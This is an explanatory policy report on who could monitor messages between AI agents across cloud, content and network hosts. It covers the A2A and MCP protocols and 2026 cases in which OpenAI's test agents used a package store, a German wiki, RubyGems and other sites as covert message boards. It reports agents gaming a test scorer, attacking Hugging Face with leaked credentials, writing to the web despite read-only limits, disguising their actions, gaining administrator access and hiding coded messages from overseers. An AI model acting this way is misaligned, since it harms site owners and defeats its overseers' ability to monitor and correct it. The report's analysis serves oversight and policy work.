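# Monitoring messages between AI agents across hosting platforms: the proposals and what they would require of hosting providers

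## How AI agents exchange messages and who carries them

An AI agent is an AI model set up to pursue a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a terminal. An agent told to buy spare parts, for example, will look up suppliers, compare prices, place the order and report back. Tasks like this bring agents into contact with other agents, which work for other people and run on other companies' machines. Most of the messages they exchange are presumably routine, such as delivery dates. But agents can also send each other stolen passwords or plans for breaking into computers, so people now disagree about who should monitor the messages and what the companies that carry them should have to do.

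The developer is the company that trains the model an agent runs on. The operator is the person or organisation that sets the agent to work, and may also be the developer. A hosting provider is any organisation whose systems run agents or store or carry their messages. Some hosting providers are cloud providers, which rent out the computers on which agents or models run. Others are content hosts, which store what users post. These include wikis, code repositories and package registries, where programmers download ready-made software. Agent platforms are services built for agents to meet, post or trade messages. A network operator moves the data between machines. One company can have several of these roles. Google, for instance, trains models, rents out computers and wrote one of the two protocols described below.

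*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) uses the word "agent" more broadly, for any system that uses AI to choose and take actions towards a goal without a human approving each one, including drones and robots. For monitoring, it is more useful to distinguish agents by who runs them. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) separates closed groups of agents, which work under a single system of control, from open ones, where agents from different developers find each other and collaborate. The owner of a closed group can record every message in it, but an open group has no owner who can do this. The disagreements over hosting providers are about open groups.

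### Messages sent through a protocol

A protocol is a published set of rules for the form and order of messages. The two that matter most here are Agent2Agent (A2A) and the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Google published A2A in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June. Since August 2026, both A2A and MCP have been part of the Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after open standards for agents.

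*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for programmers, lists four things that A2A standardises. An agent card is a small public file that gives an agent's identity, what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in. A task is a unit of work with its own number, a history, and a state such as "working" or "completed". A message consists of text, files or structured data. An artifact is whatever the task produced, such as a price quote. The design assumes that the agent at the other end is opaque, so the caller cannot see its tools, memory, model or plan.

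MCP, by contrast, covers exchanges between an agent and a tool or a source of data, such as a stock database. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) specifies that the agent's side sends a request naming an operation, and the tool's side returns a result or an error. Agents that talk to each other over A2A will commonly call their own tools over MCP. MCP is already very widely used. When Model Context Protocol (2026) announced the latest version in July, it put downloads of its main software kits at close to half a billion a month.

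Both protocols define the message format and leave supervision to others. The A2A specification requires encryption in production and requires the receiving server to check the credentials on every request. Each agent's owner then decides who may do what. The specification recommends, but does not require, that agents keep an audit trail and watch for odd patterns, such as a burst of new tasks. The resulting records stay with whoever runs the agent. The specification also instructs owners to keep personal data out of their logs unless they need it and protect it properly, which is in tension with any scheme that relies on full logs.

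The omission is deliberate. A2A's guidance for companies is to treat a remote agent as an ordinary web application and to use the monitoring and access controls they already have. This division of labour is sensible inside one firm, but it leaves no one responsible for monitoring and access control between firms.

The protocols also do little to verify identity. A2A identifies users and clients through the login that accompanies a request, not in the message body. An owner can sign an agent card to show that nobody has altered it, but Ghumare notes that the reader must still decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key. A2A has no standard registry for looking up agents. In MCP, client and server each report their own name, the protocol does not verify either, and the specification advises against relying on them for security decisions. Blycha and colleagues conclude that current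 protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They have an interest in this gap being large because they are promoting their own registration scheme, but the specifications show that it exists.

### Messages left in a shared place

Agents can also exchange messages without a protocol. One agent writes text where another can read it, such as on a wiki page, in a code repository comment, or in the description field of a software package. The two agents need not be running at the same time or know each other's network address, and to the content host the exchange looks like an ordinary upload followed by an ordinary visit. Agents can also communicate this way through a shared MCP tool if it lets them save notes.

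Some agents exchange messages in shared places built for the purpose, such as Moltbook, a social network for agents. Moltbook had more than 770,000 registered agents, of which about 90,704 were active over an initial three-week period. These figures appear in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, which takes them from an earlier analysis. Agents also use unsanctioned message boards, which are shared places where they exchange messages without permission from their operator or the host. In 2026, researchers found thousands of messages on systems whose owners had never agreed to carry them.

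### One negotiation from end to end

Suppose a bicycle maker wants to buy 2,000 brake cables. Its agent's software runs on a computer rented from a cloud provider, Cloud A. The software calls a model on the model developer's servers through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. A cable supplier's agent runs on another provider, Cloud B, and uses a model from a different developer.

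The bicycle maker tells its agent to pay at most €4 a cable. The agent's software sends this instruction to the model through the API, and the model returns the text of an opening offer of €3.20. The software then fetches the supplier's agent card from a fixed address on the supplier's website, finds an endpoint it can use, and posts the offer there. The request carries a message number, the text of the offer and, in a separate header, a credential the bicycle maker obtained beforehand.

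At the supplier's end, the server decrypts the request, checks the credential and opens a task with its own number. The supplier's agent passes the offer to its model, again through a developer's API, then queries an internal database over MCP for the stock level and the lowest acceptable price. The buyer's side sees none of this. The supplier's agent returns the task in the state "input required", with a question about the delivery date. The buyer's agent answers under the same task number, and the supplier's agent completes the task by returning a quote of €3.70 as an artifact.

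The quote can come back by a different route from the offer. A2A lets the buyer's agent check repeatedly for updates, hold a connection open, or give a web address where the supplier's server will send a notice when the work is done. In one of the specification's examples, an agent accepts a request for a sales report at 11:00 and sends the completion notice over a new connection at 18:30, so anyone watching only the first connection would miss the answer.

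What each company could see of these messages depends mostly on where encryption ends. HTTPS, the standard encryption for web traffic, hides a message from everyone except those at the two ends of a connection. The table shows what each company could see, based on this and on the two protocols. What a company keeps depends on its settings and contracts. The row for content hosts and agent platforms applies if the two agents had haggled on a shared page instead.

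| Party | Content without encryption | Content with HTTPS | Account | Network address | Timing | The reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's API | Readable | Readable, because the connection ends at the developer's servers | The customer who pays for the model | The machine that calls the model, not the other agent's | Each call to the model | Readable once the agent passes it to the model |
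| Cloud provider | Readable | Hidden, unless the provider runs the service that decrypts it | The customer who rents the machine | Both ends | Yes | Same as content |
| Content host or agent platform | Readable | Readable, unless the agents encrypted the text themselves | The account that posts, if the host requires one | Whoever posts or reads | Each post and each visit | Readable if the other agent posts it there |
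| Network operator | Readable | Hidden | Only account details sent unencrypted | Both ends | Yes, with message size | Size and timing; text only if unencrypted |

Two of these rows can change a lot depending on the set-up. If the operator downloads an open model and runs it on a rented machine, no messages pass through the developer's API, so the developer sees nothing. The cloud provider can see more if it sells more than bare machines. Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare all offer managed services for MCP traffic, and a provider whose own gateway receives the requests can read them. The July 2026 version of MCP makes part of this easier, because each web request now carries the type of operation, and each tool call the name of the tool, in headers that a gateway can read without opening the body. The headers would show that an agent had called a tool named "search", but not what it was searching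 for.

### Who holds which half of the record

After the sale, the bicycle maker and the supplier each have a record of the messages they exchanged. The bicycle maker's record also includes its own instruction and the €4 ceiling, while the supplier's includes the stock query and its lowest price. Neither record shows the reasons behind both sides' messages.

The AI developers and cloud providers serving the two firms hold less information. The buyer's developer has the instruction, the model's output and any replies the agent fed back to the model, but these don't establish whether the offer was sent or who received it. The supplier's developer has the equivalent records for the supplier's agent, with the same limits. Cloud A knows that its customer's machine contacted an address at Cloud B, and when. Cloud B knows that its customer's machine was contacted from an address at Cloud A, and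 when. If the two agents had instead agreed to fix the resale price of brake cables, a cloud provider with only encrypted traffic could not have told that agreement from an honest sale. If the agents had used a shared page, its host would have the whole conversation but very little idea who was behind it or why.

Engineers face the same split when they debug agents. According to AGNTCY's *Observe SDK*, the documentation for a kit that records what agents do, agents that keep their records in isolation produce fragmented traces, one per agent. A2A recommends that each side pass along a trace identifier, a number that marks entries in separate logs as parts of one exchange, and MCP reserves an optional field for it. The identifier helps only if somebody collects both logs. MCP has also dropped the session, so each request is now independent and can go to any of a provider's machines. To reconstruct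 a conversation, a provider has to look for identifiers inside the requests, and an agent trying to hide would be unlikely to supply them.

### Kinds of monitoring

The rest of the dispute distinguishes between a message's content and its metadata. Content is what the message says, such as the price of €3.20 a cable in the brake cable sale, and metadata is who sent it, to whom, when, from where and how large it was. Encryption in transit hides the content from a network operator but leaves much of the metadata visible. The tool names in MCP's headers fall somewhere between the two, since a tool's name can reveal a fair amount about the request.

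Real-time monitoring means checking messages as they pass, early enough to stop them. The buyer's developer could check the offer before it leaves the model, or a gateway at Cloud B could check it before the supplier's agent reads it. Retrospective monitoring means keeping records and examining them later. Cloud A, for example, might examine its records after the supplier complains. This requires less of the host when a message is sent, but the message has already arrived by the time anyone examines it, and the host must store records about many customers who did nothing wrong.

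In single-platform monitoring, Cloud A examines only its own records and sees one end of the negotiation. Cross-platform monitoring combines records from more than one hosting provider to show an exchange that no single provider can see in full. In this example, Cloud A and Cloud B would have to match their logs, so two competitors would be sharing data about their customers.

There are four main views on who should monitor agents' messages. The first is that developers should monitor their own agents, whose instructions and output often pass through the developers' servers, and report problems to the hosts concerned. The second is that hosts should leave messages unread but ask for an agent identifier, a credential that shows that a request comes from an agent and who is responsible for that agent. The third, more demanding view is that hosting providers should record and inspect agent traffic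 and cut off agents responsible for misuse. The fourth, opposed to the third, is that hosting providers should do no general monitoring, which means checking all users' messages without prior suspicion of any of them.

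## The agent message boards found in 2026 and what their hosts saw

All four views rest on assumptions about what a host can notice on its own systems. Cases that came to light between July and October 2026 give some evidence about this. Apart from Moltbook, the cases below involve agents that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was training or testing, so OpenAI was both their developer and their operator. The hosts ranged from OpenAI to a retired software developer in Austria. Several noticed a problem within days or weeks, usually because of a flood of traffic or strange new pages, but finding out whose agents had caused it generally took months.

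### The package store inside OpenAI

Artifactory is a program that companies use to store software packages for their own machines to install. OpenAI ran a copy for its agents. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and OpenAI meant the agents to have no contact with each other. But they all installed packages from the same store, and Artifactory does not separate different users' activity. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that an agent could see what others were fetching. The permission it needed to install a package also let it leave text in the store for other agents to read.

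OpenAI had early signs of trouble there. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, a collusion.wiki report mainly about the German wiki described below, gives the dates from OpenAI's own account. Agents began writing to each other inside OpenAI on 12 May, and on 26 May some of them used the store to reach the internet. On 27 June a security alert flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced it to evaluations (tests of the models) and decided that the run did not need to stop. Between 4 and 6 July the package server had trouble handling the load from agents, so OpenAI opened a security incident and rebuilt the server.

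A new board appeared two days later. On 8 July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through a given flaw. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents that looked for a way to cheat were usually the ones with those tasks. One of them set up the main board that evening. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, most of them about ways to trick the program that scored the test. One agent acted as organiser and sent hundreds of assignments to others.

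On 10 July an agent posted working login details for Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. The agents were searching Hugging Face for clues about how ExploitGym's scorer worked. By the afternoon of 11 July about 700 of them were attacking the site. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 60% of the messages and files on the board at that point concerned the attack.

OpenAI was in a better position to see this activity than any outside host would be. It held the messages in readable form, along with each agent's transcript, including the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Even so, the messages were hard to read. One request for help was a string of more than 150 capital letters, digits and underscores with no spaces, and someone glancing at a list of files could easily have mistaken it for meaningless machine output.

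Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that its own models were behind it, according to a consultant's blog post, *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026). OpenAI had discovered this on 20 July according to its August technical report, or on 19 July according to *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). By then the attack had been over for about a week. Activity on the board had been lower since 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended. Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many ended at once.

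Januschewsky also cites a New York Times report that for two months nobody noticed what the agents were doing. OpenAI's staff did notice the network activity in June and the overload in July, but they seem to have missed that agents were writing to each other, even though the messages were on the company's own server.

The investigation's limits affect how much weight these details can bear. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which the three estimate was worth about $400,000. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and left out the earlier incidents from training. A small fraction of the messages was missing from their data, and they had to leave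 much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

They also found that agents had tampered with some of the evidence. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had disguised at least one action to look like a different command. Towards the end of the period, agents also obtained administrator access to the package store. An agent with that kind of access might be able to alter a host's own logs, which is a problem for any plan that relies on them.

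### The German wiki

DseWiki is a 25-year-old German-language wiki for programmers. By 2026 it was almost inactive, with 20 edits in the previous decade. Like Wikipedia, it let visitors change its pages. The wiki publishes its logs, so the people who ran it and anyone else could read everything the agents wrote, along with the name each agent gave, the time and the network address.

The agents made their first successful edit on 24 May, when they posted lists of useful links. According to Willison's timeline, a human moderator noticed the spam and cleaned it up on 2 June, nine days later, which was quick for a site that hardly anyone used. The agents returned on 16 June and made about 13,000 edits over the following week. The administrator was deleting roughly 100 pages a day while about 400 new ones appeared. On 19 June one agent warned the others that pages were being deleted in alphabetical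 order, and it made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ so that it would last longer. Other agents posed as the site's moderators. The editing stopped abruptly on 22 June, then resumed briefly on 1 and 2 July.

Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and three co-authors published their findings on collusion.wiki on 4 September. Their best guess is that OpenAI had given the agents a timed research exercise, usually with five rounds of questions. Different agents got some of the same questions, so an agent that had finished a round could leave the answers for the next agent. OpenAI had meant the agents only to read the web, but they found a way to write to it.

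The wiki's records suggested that the agents were OpenAI's but did not prove it. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reported that the agents used about 3,700 names they had invented. Roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", according to Fortune (2026), but anyone can choose such a name. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* gives stronger evidence. It reports that about 98.5% of nearly 17,000 agent edits came from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other customers. Microsoft presumably knew which customer was renting the machines, but the wiki's operator had no way to look this up.

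The logs also recorded visits from network addresses linked to OpenAI. The first came on 21 June, the day before the agents stopped, and 33 such addresses visited on 26 June. Von Arx and her co-authors conclude that OpenAI found the board and probably shut the agents down. The timing fits, and it is hard to think of another reason for so many addresses linked to one company to visit a dormant German programming wiki. Still, the logs can't show what the visitors understood or did afterwards.

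As far as is known, nobody told the hosts. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, told Reuters in September that OpenAI had not been in touch. He said DseWiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up, and he held the people and organisations behind the agents responsible. CNA reprinted the Reuters report as *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*.

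The researchers found the wiki in late August, two months after the agents had left. After the Hugging Face attack, they had started looking for traces of other agents on the open web. They asked Kimi K3, a language model, what kinds of website software might let agents write to a site, then checked candidates based on its suggestions, which included early wikis. Most of the conversation happened to survive because DseWiki keeps a copy of every edit longer than 64 characters, even after someone deletes the page. Some pages on sites that keep less of their edit history are permanently lost.

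OpenAI's public account changed within a day. On 4 September a spokesperson said that the company could not meaningfully respond to a report it had not been able to review. In Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, OpenAI also said that the German activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach, and it denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. Von Arx and her co-authors agree that the wiki agents were probably separate from those that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's claim that it could not meaningfully respond is less convincing. It may not have seen the report, but if the June visitors were its staff, it already knew about the wiki.

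On 5 September OpenAI confirmed on X that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, and said its practices for disclosing such behaviour needed to expand. It did not immediately answer when Reuters asked what it had known or why it had waited, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026). The news agency dpa, in a report carried by 24 Chasa's *„ОупънЕйАй“ призна за злоупотреби на нейни агенти с германски сайт*, also noted that OpenAI had confirmed the source of the activity but not the details. OpenAI's confirmation settles whose agents they were, but the number of messages still rests on the researchers' analysis and depends on what is counted. The first news reports gave more than 15,000 edits, while the researchers reported about 18,000 posts. In a letter of 9 September, the Office of Senator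 Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI how it had failed to notice "nearly 20,000".

### More than ten other sites

Within days of the wiki story, other people found more boards. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers finding one new site after another. On 9 September, Reuters reported that six sets of investigators had found the agents' messages on more than ten previously undisclosed sites.

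The investigators' counts differ. Kenneth Russell DeGraff, a software developer, found traces on at least 10 sites. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a Californian non-profit, counted 18, and Von Arx's group counted 23. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) gives a figure of 12 or more. Reuters could not check every claim, but all the investigators it spoke to agreed that the number was above ten.

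Most of them started from DseWiki and searched other sites for the same strings of text, the same or similar user names, or work on the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa. Some traced network addresses to Azure. A long string that appears on two unrelated sites in the same week is good evidence of a common source. A similar user name is much weaker evidence, which may explain part of the spread between 10 and 23.

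Most of the sites were obscure, and they all let strangers leave text. They included a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts high school teacher set up in 2008, the personal websites of two Polish tech workers, a wiki about brain-stretching games and a hobbyist site about text editors. Agents had also used link shorteners, which turn long web addresses into short ones, run by Vanderbilt University and the University of Toronto. The University of Toronto told Reuters that it was looking into the matter. Vanderbilt and the owners of the small sites did not reply. Some of these owners may never have known that agents were using their sites.

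### The flood of packages at RubyGems

RubyGems, the main public registry for software written in the Ruby programming language, is larger and better staffed than any of the wikis, and it noticed its agents almost at once. On 11 and 12 May, agents uploaded more than 2,000 packages. The security team saw a traffic spike that looked like an attempt to knock the service offline and closed new sign-ups for four days. It also removed more than 500 packages, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, i suoi agenti dietro l’attacco a RubyGems di maggio*. After sign-ups reopened, agents published another 88 packages, the last on 18 June.

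The team did not know who was responsible, and people working on the case assumed the attackers were human. Nightingale did not publish a report blaming OpenAI's agents until 11 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* summarises the grounds. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their name or as their author. Agents had also used the same methods as the agents on the German wiki to access 49 of the same files. In a second post, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Willison finds the similarity with the wiki the most persuasive evidence, because OpenAI had by then admitted that the wiki agents were its own. The "oai" labels alone would prove little, for the same reason that the names on DseWiki prove little.

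OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems, but disagreed about what they had been doing. It said they had used the platform to reach the internet for "benign tasks" and to collect public information. That describes much of what they fetched, including council documents from British local government websites, but not everything Nightingale reported. On 12 May agents also tried to steal other users' API keys, the credentials that let a developer publish packages, through a flaw that RubyGems only learned of in July. Ruby Central, the non-profit behind the registry, says the attempt failed. In TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure*, the researchers are more cautious, saying that RubyGems found no sign that anyone had used the flaw, but that they can't rule it out.

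RubyGems is a doubtful example of a message board. The published accounts describe packages that fetched documents and stored the results in further packages, but they don't describe agents answering each other, as agents did on the wiki. The difference may not matter much to a host, since the same packages could have carried either fetched documents or messages between agents.

Nightingale understood from people in the Ruby community that OpenAI had never told RubyGems it was responsible. If so, Willison thinks either OpenAI could not tell from its own logs that its agents had flooded the registry, even after the Hugging Face and wiki incidents, or it knew and chose not to say. The first would mean that the developer's records were less useful than they should be, and the second that even useful records don't help a host if the developer doesn't report what it finds.

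### Wikimedia's search of its own systems

After the other cases came out, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own records for OpenAI's agents. It published the results on 5 October in *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026). It found edits that it believes came from these agents, nearly all of them tests in sandbox areas that ordinary readers don't see. A few edits changed the settings of a citation tool, apparently so that agents could use it to fetch data from other sites. Wikipedia lets bots edit if their owners disclose them and the community approves, but nobody had asked for approval for these agents.

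Agents had also left notes about their tasks on Etherpad, a public note-taking tool that Wikimedia hosts. The foundation found no evidence that agents had used its systems to coordinate, although this looks like the start of a message board. An agent may write notes in a public place only for its own use, and a host that counted every such note as a message between agents would overstate the problem.

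The agents' traffic burdened Wikimedia more than their notes did. The agents made millions of automated requests and hundreds of thousands of queries to Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts, and the foundation thinks this may have contributed to a partial outage of the query service in May. Khaleej Times' *Wikipedia operator says OpenAI rogue agents made 'potentially malicious' edits* (2026) reports Wikimedia as saying that the agents seemed to have triggered the disruption, which is a stronger claim than the one in the foundation's own statement. OpenAI has said it is working with Wikimedia on the findings. The company has not verified that its agents contributed to the outage, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems*.

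Wikimedia has a security team and years of experience with bots, but it still complained that the activity was hard to trace to its source. Selena Deckelmann, its chief product and technology officer, said the burden was falling on everyone else, including smaller organisations. In Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026), she asks AI companies to at least make their systems easy for site owners to identify.

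### Moltbook, where agents are welcome

Unlike DseWiki, Moltbook is a social network whose owner wanted agents to post there. Matt Schlicht, an American entrepreneur, opened it in January 2026. It works much like Reddit, with topic pages, comments and votes, but under its rules only agents post and people only read. To register an agent, a person has to claim it through an account on X, so the host has at least one human account linked to each claimed agent, which DseWiki's operator did not have.

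Schlicht left much of Moltbook's day-to-day moderation to his own AI agent, which read what other agents wrote, greeted new members, deleted spam and banned accounts. The site had no reliable way to tell an agent from a person running a script. In February 2026, researchers at Wiz, a security company, found its database open to outsiders. The database held about 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners. Meta bought Moltbook in March.

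A forum of this kind is easier to monitor in one respect, because the host expects agents and can set terms before they post. But monitoring one would not have caught the agents on DseWiki, which were trying to pass test answers to each other and had no reason to do so on a site with a moderator and an audience.

### How the cases came to light

The table compares the four outside hosts for which dates are available. It excludes OpenAI's package store because OpenAI was both the host and the developer.

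| Host | What the host noticed | Who publicly named OpenAI's agents | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems | A burst of traffic and packages, 11–12 May | Nightingale, 11 September | About four months |
| Wikimedia | A partial outage, 13 May, possibly due to the agents | Wikimedia, 5 October | Nearly five months |
| DseWiki | Spam pages, 2 June | Von Arx and her co-authors, 4 September | About three months |
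| Hugging Face | A break-in, disclosed 16 July | OpenAI, 21 July | Five days |

Hugging Face got its answer quickly because the developer checked its own records and reported what it found. In the other three cases, the host or outside researchers had to investigate. Hosts noticed volume or damage, such as too many packages or pages. A board with ten messages a day on an unmaintained site would probably have stayed up for as long as the agents had a use for it.

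Nobody could have tied the RubyGems packages to OpenAI with much confidence from RubyGems' records alone. The researchers made the link months after the event by comparing those records with what agents had left on DseWiki. Volunteers could do this without anyone's permission because both sets of records were public, unlike cloud providers' logs.

The search method also affected which boards were found. Investigators searched public sites for names containing "OpenAI" and for text that had already appeared on DseWiki. They would have missed agents that used neutral names, encrypted their notes or wrote in a private workspace, and they had little chance of finding agents from another developer. Wikimedia also focused its search on OpenAI. Nearly all the known boards therefore involve OpenAI's agents, which is little evidence of how other companies' agents behave. Infosecurity Magazine notes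 that Anthropic, a rival developer, had by September disclosed four incidents in which its agents got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, though these were intrusions, not message boards.

The cases also don't show how common this behavior is, because nobody has a count of the sites that investigators searched without finding anything, or of all the agents that OpenAI ran in those months. Yoon told Reuters that there was almost certainly more activity that investigators didn't know about, and Von Arx cautioned that every estimate was incomplete. The agents on the unsanctioned boards were also in training or under test, often with a time limit or an impossible task, which gave them an unusually strong reason to look for help. The boards found so far offer almost no evidence about what agents doing ordinary work, such as buying brake cables for a bicycle maker, write to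 each other.

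## The view that developers should monitor their own agents and report to hosts

Hugging Face learned quickly whose agents had attacked it because OpenAI searched its own records and published the answer, while the other outside hosts waited months. Those who want developers to monitor their own agents are in effect asking them to do what OpenAI did for Hugging Face every time, preferably faster, by noticing the problem, stopping the agents and telling the host. Since July, developers have made several promises of this kind and members of Congress have proposed bills that would make parts of them law, but most of these measures do little for the host.

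### Why developers are well placed to monitor

A developer that operates its own agents, as OpenAI did in the 2026 cases, has their instructions, chain of thought and record of actions, while a host sees only what the agents do on its own site. A coded file name like the one in OpenAI's package store means very little to a host, but the developer can read the agent's chain of thought from just before it created the file. The developer can also check the agent's instructions, which often determine whether there is a problem. For example, an edit to a wiki is a fault if the agent was only meant to read the web, but may be harmless if the operator asked for it.

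The developer can also stop the agents. DseWiki's administrator could not delete pages as fast as agents created them, and the agents stopped most likely because OpenAI shut them down. RubyGems had to close sign-ups to everyone to block new accounts.

Some supporters add an argument from fairness. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, says that agents are products and that "if you break it, you pay for it" should apply to the companies that make them. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he predicts that developers who expected to pay for damage would take more care over training. The hosts in the 2026 cases did much of the cleanup, although they had not chosen to take part in OpenAI's training runs.

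The argument from information is weaker when an agent's developer is not its operator. In the brake cable sale, only the bicycle maker, as operator, could show on the buyer's side that the offer was sent. A rule that puts every duty on developers would therefore miss some evidence. Several of the bills below also cover operators.

A developer can also have records of its agents' activity without knowing what is in them. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that agents now do so much, so fast, that people often cannot supervise them in detail. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems.

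### What developers have promised since July

OpenAI confirmed in July that its models had attacked Hugging Face and said it was adding stronger protections around future training and evaluations, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. This promise covers the kind of runs that produced the unsanctioned message boards, but not agents that customers operate.

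In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that leading AI companies give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with desks, badges and company laptops. Anthropic said it would do this, and Sam Altman quickly committed OpenAI to the same, according to an Associated Press report in New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. Evaluators working in the building all year might notice things that Wijk and colleagues could not in six days with a fixed set of dates. But their task would be to monitor the company's safety practices, and the commitment as reported does not include contacting affected sites.

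On 16 September, OpenAI made the promise most relevant to hosts in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The voluntary framework sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose misalignment, which it defines broadly as behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee can flag a case, and senior safety and alignment staff decide whether to investigate it and whether to publish.

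Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases go on a "slow track" with no fixed timetable. Investigators are supposed to ask in each case whether it affected anyone outside the company, but "potential third-party notification" is mentioned only as part of the slow track. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the slow track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

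The framework covers notice to affected hosts only as a possibility, and only in the one track without a deadline. OpenAI would probably take longest over the cases in which a host most needs to hear quickly. The delay is partly justified, because a case with outside victims takes longer to investigate and may involve the police. But OpenAI could send a host a two-line warning well before it is ready to publish a report.

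OpenAI released six reports along with the framework. Two describe agents passing material through shared places. In one, models used a software repository as a message board. In the other, agents shared files on a public file-hosting site although their task called for local files only. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* also quotes the company's admission that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". In an older case, a model uploaded a file to a temporary hosting service so that it could cite the file as a source. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates the file-sharing case to April 2026 and the older one to October 2025, so the public learned of the older case about eleven months after it happened.

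OpenAI has since gone further than the framework requires. It says it has notified "dozens of third parties" of what its agents did, which included getting past access controls with exposed credentials and spamming websites. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, reported this on 9 November. OpenAI's statement is the best evidence so far that a developer can trace its agents' activity to individual hosts and write to them. But the number is OpenAI's own, and it does not show how long each host had waited to be notified.

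Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also reported similar incidents months after they happened, according to the Indian Express. The industry has no common standard yet. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators, and that it is preparing ways to report incidents to the US government.

### The bills and the calendar

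All the measures that would require US developers to do more are still bills. Any that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to start again. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and that incoming committee chairs have promised to look into AI companies. But President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation. Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override his veto without Republican votes.

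### The Stop Rogue AI Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced this bill on 9 September. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards, to publish guidance on controlling agents. The sponsors' summary, in Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), divides the guidance into four parts:

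- An organisation would keep a continuous inventory of every agent on its systems.
- It would verify who built and who operates each agent, from evidence of identity and provenance (where the agent came from) and not merely on the vendor's word.
- It would monitor agents in real time for data theft, for behaviour outside their approved limits and for prompt injection, in which hidden text tricks an agent into following a stranger's instructions.
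- It would be able to allow, deny or revoke an agent's access at any time.

Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* adds that NIST would have a year from enactment to write the standards, which should cover tamper-proof logs of what agents do.

The standards would be voluntary except for federal agencies and contractors, and accounts differ on how firmly they would bind those two groups. Gottheimer's office says the bill requires both to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents, while Axios describes a push for contractors to meet the standards when they bid for new deals. The difference matters for a cloud provider with a long-running government contract, because Axios's account mentions only new deals.

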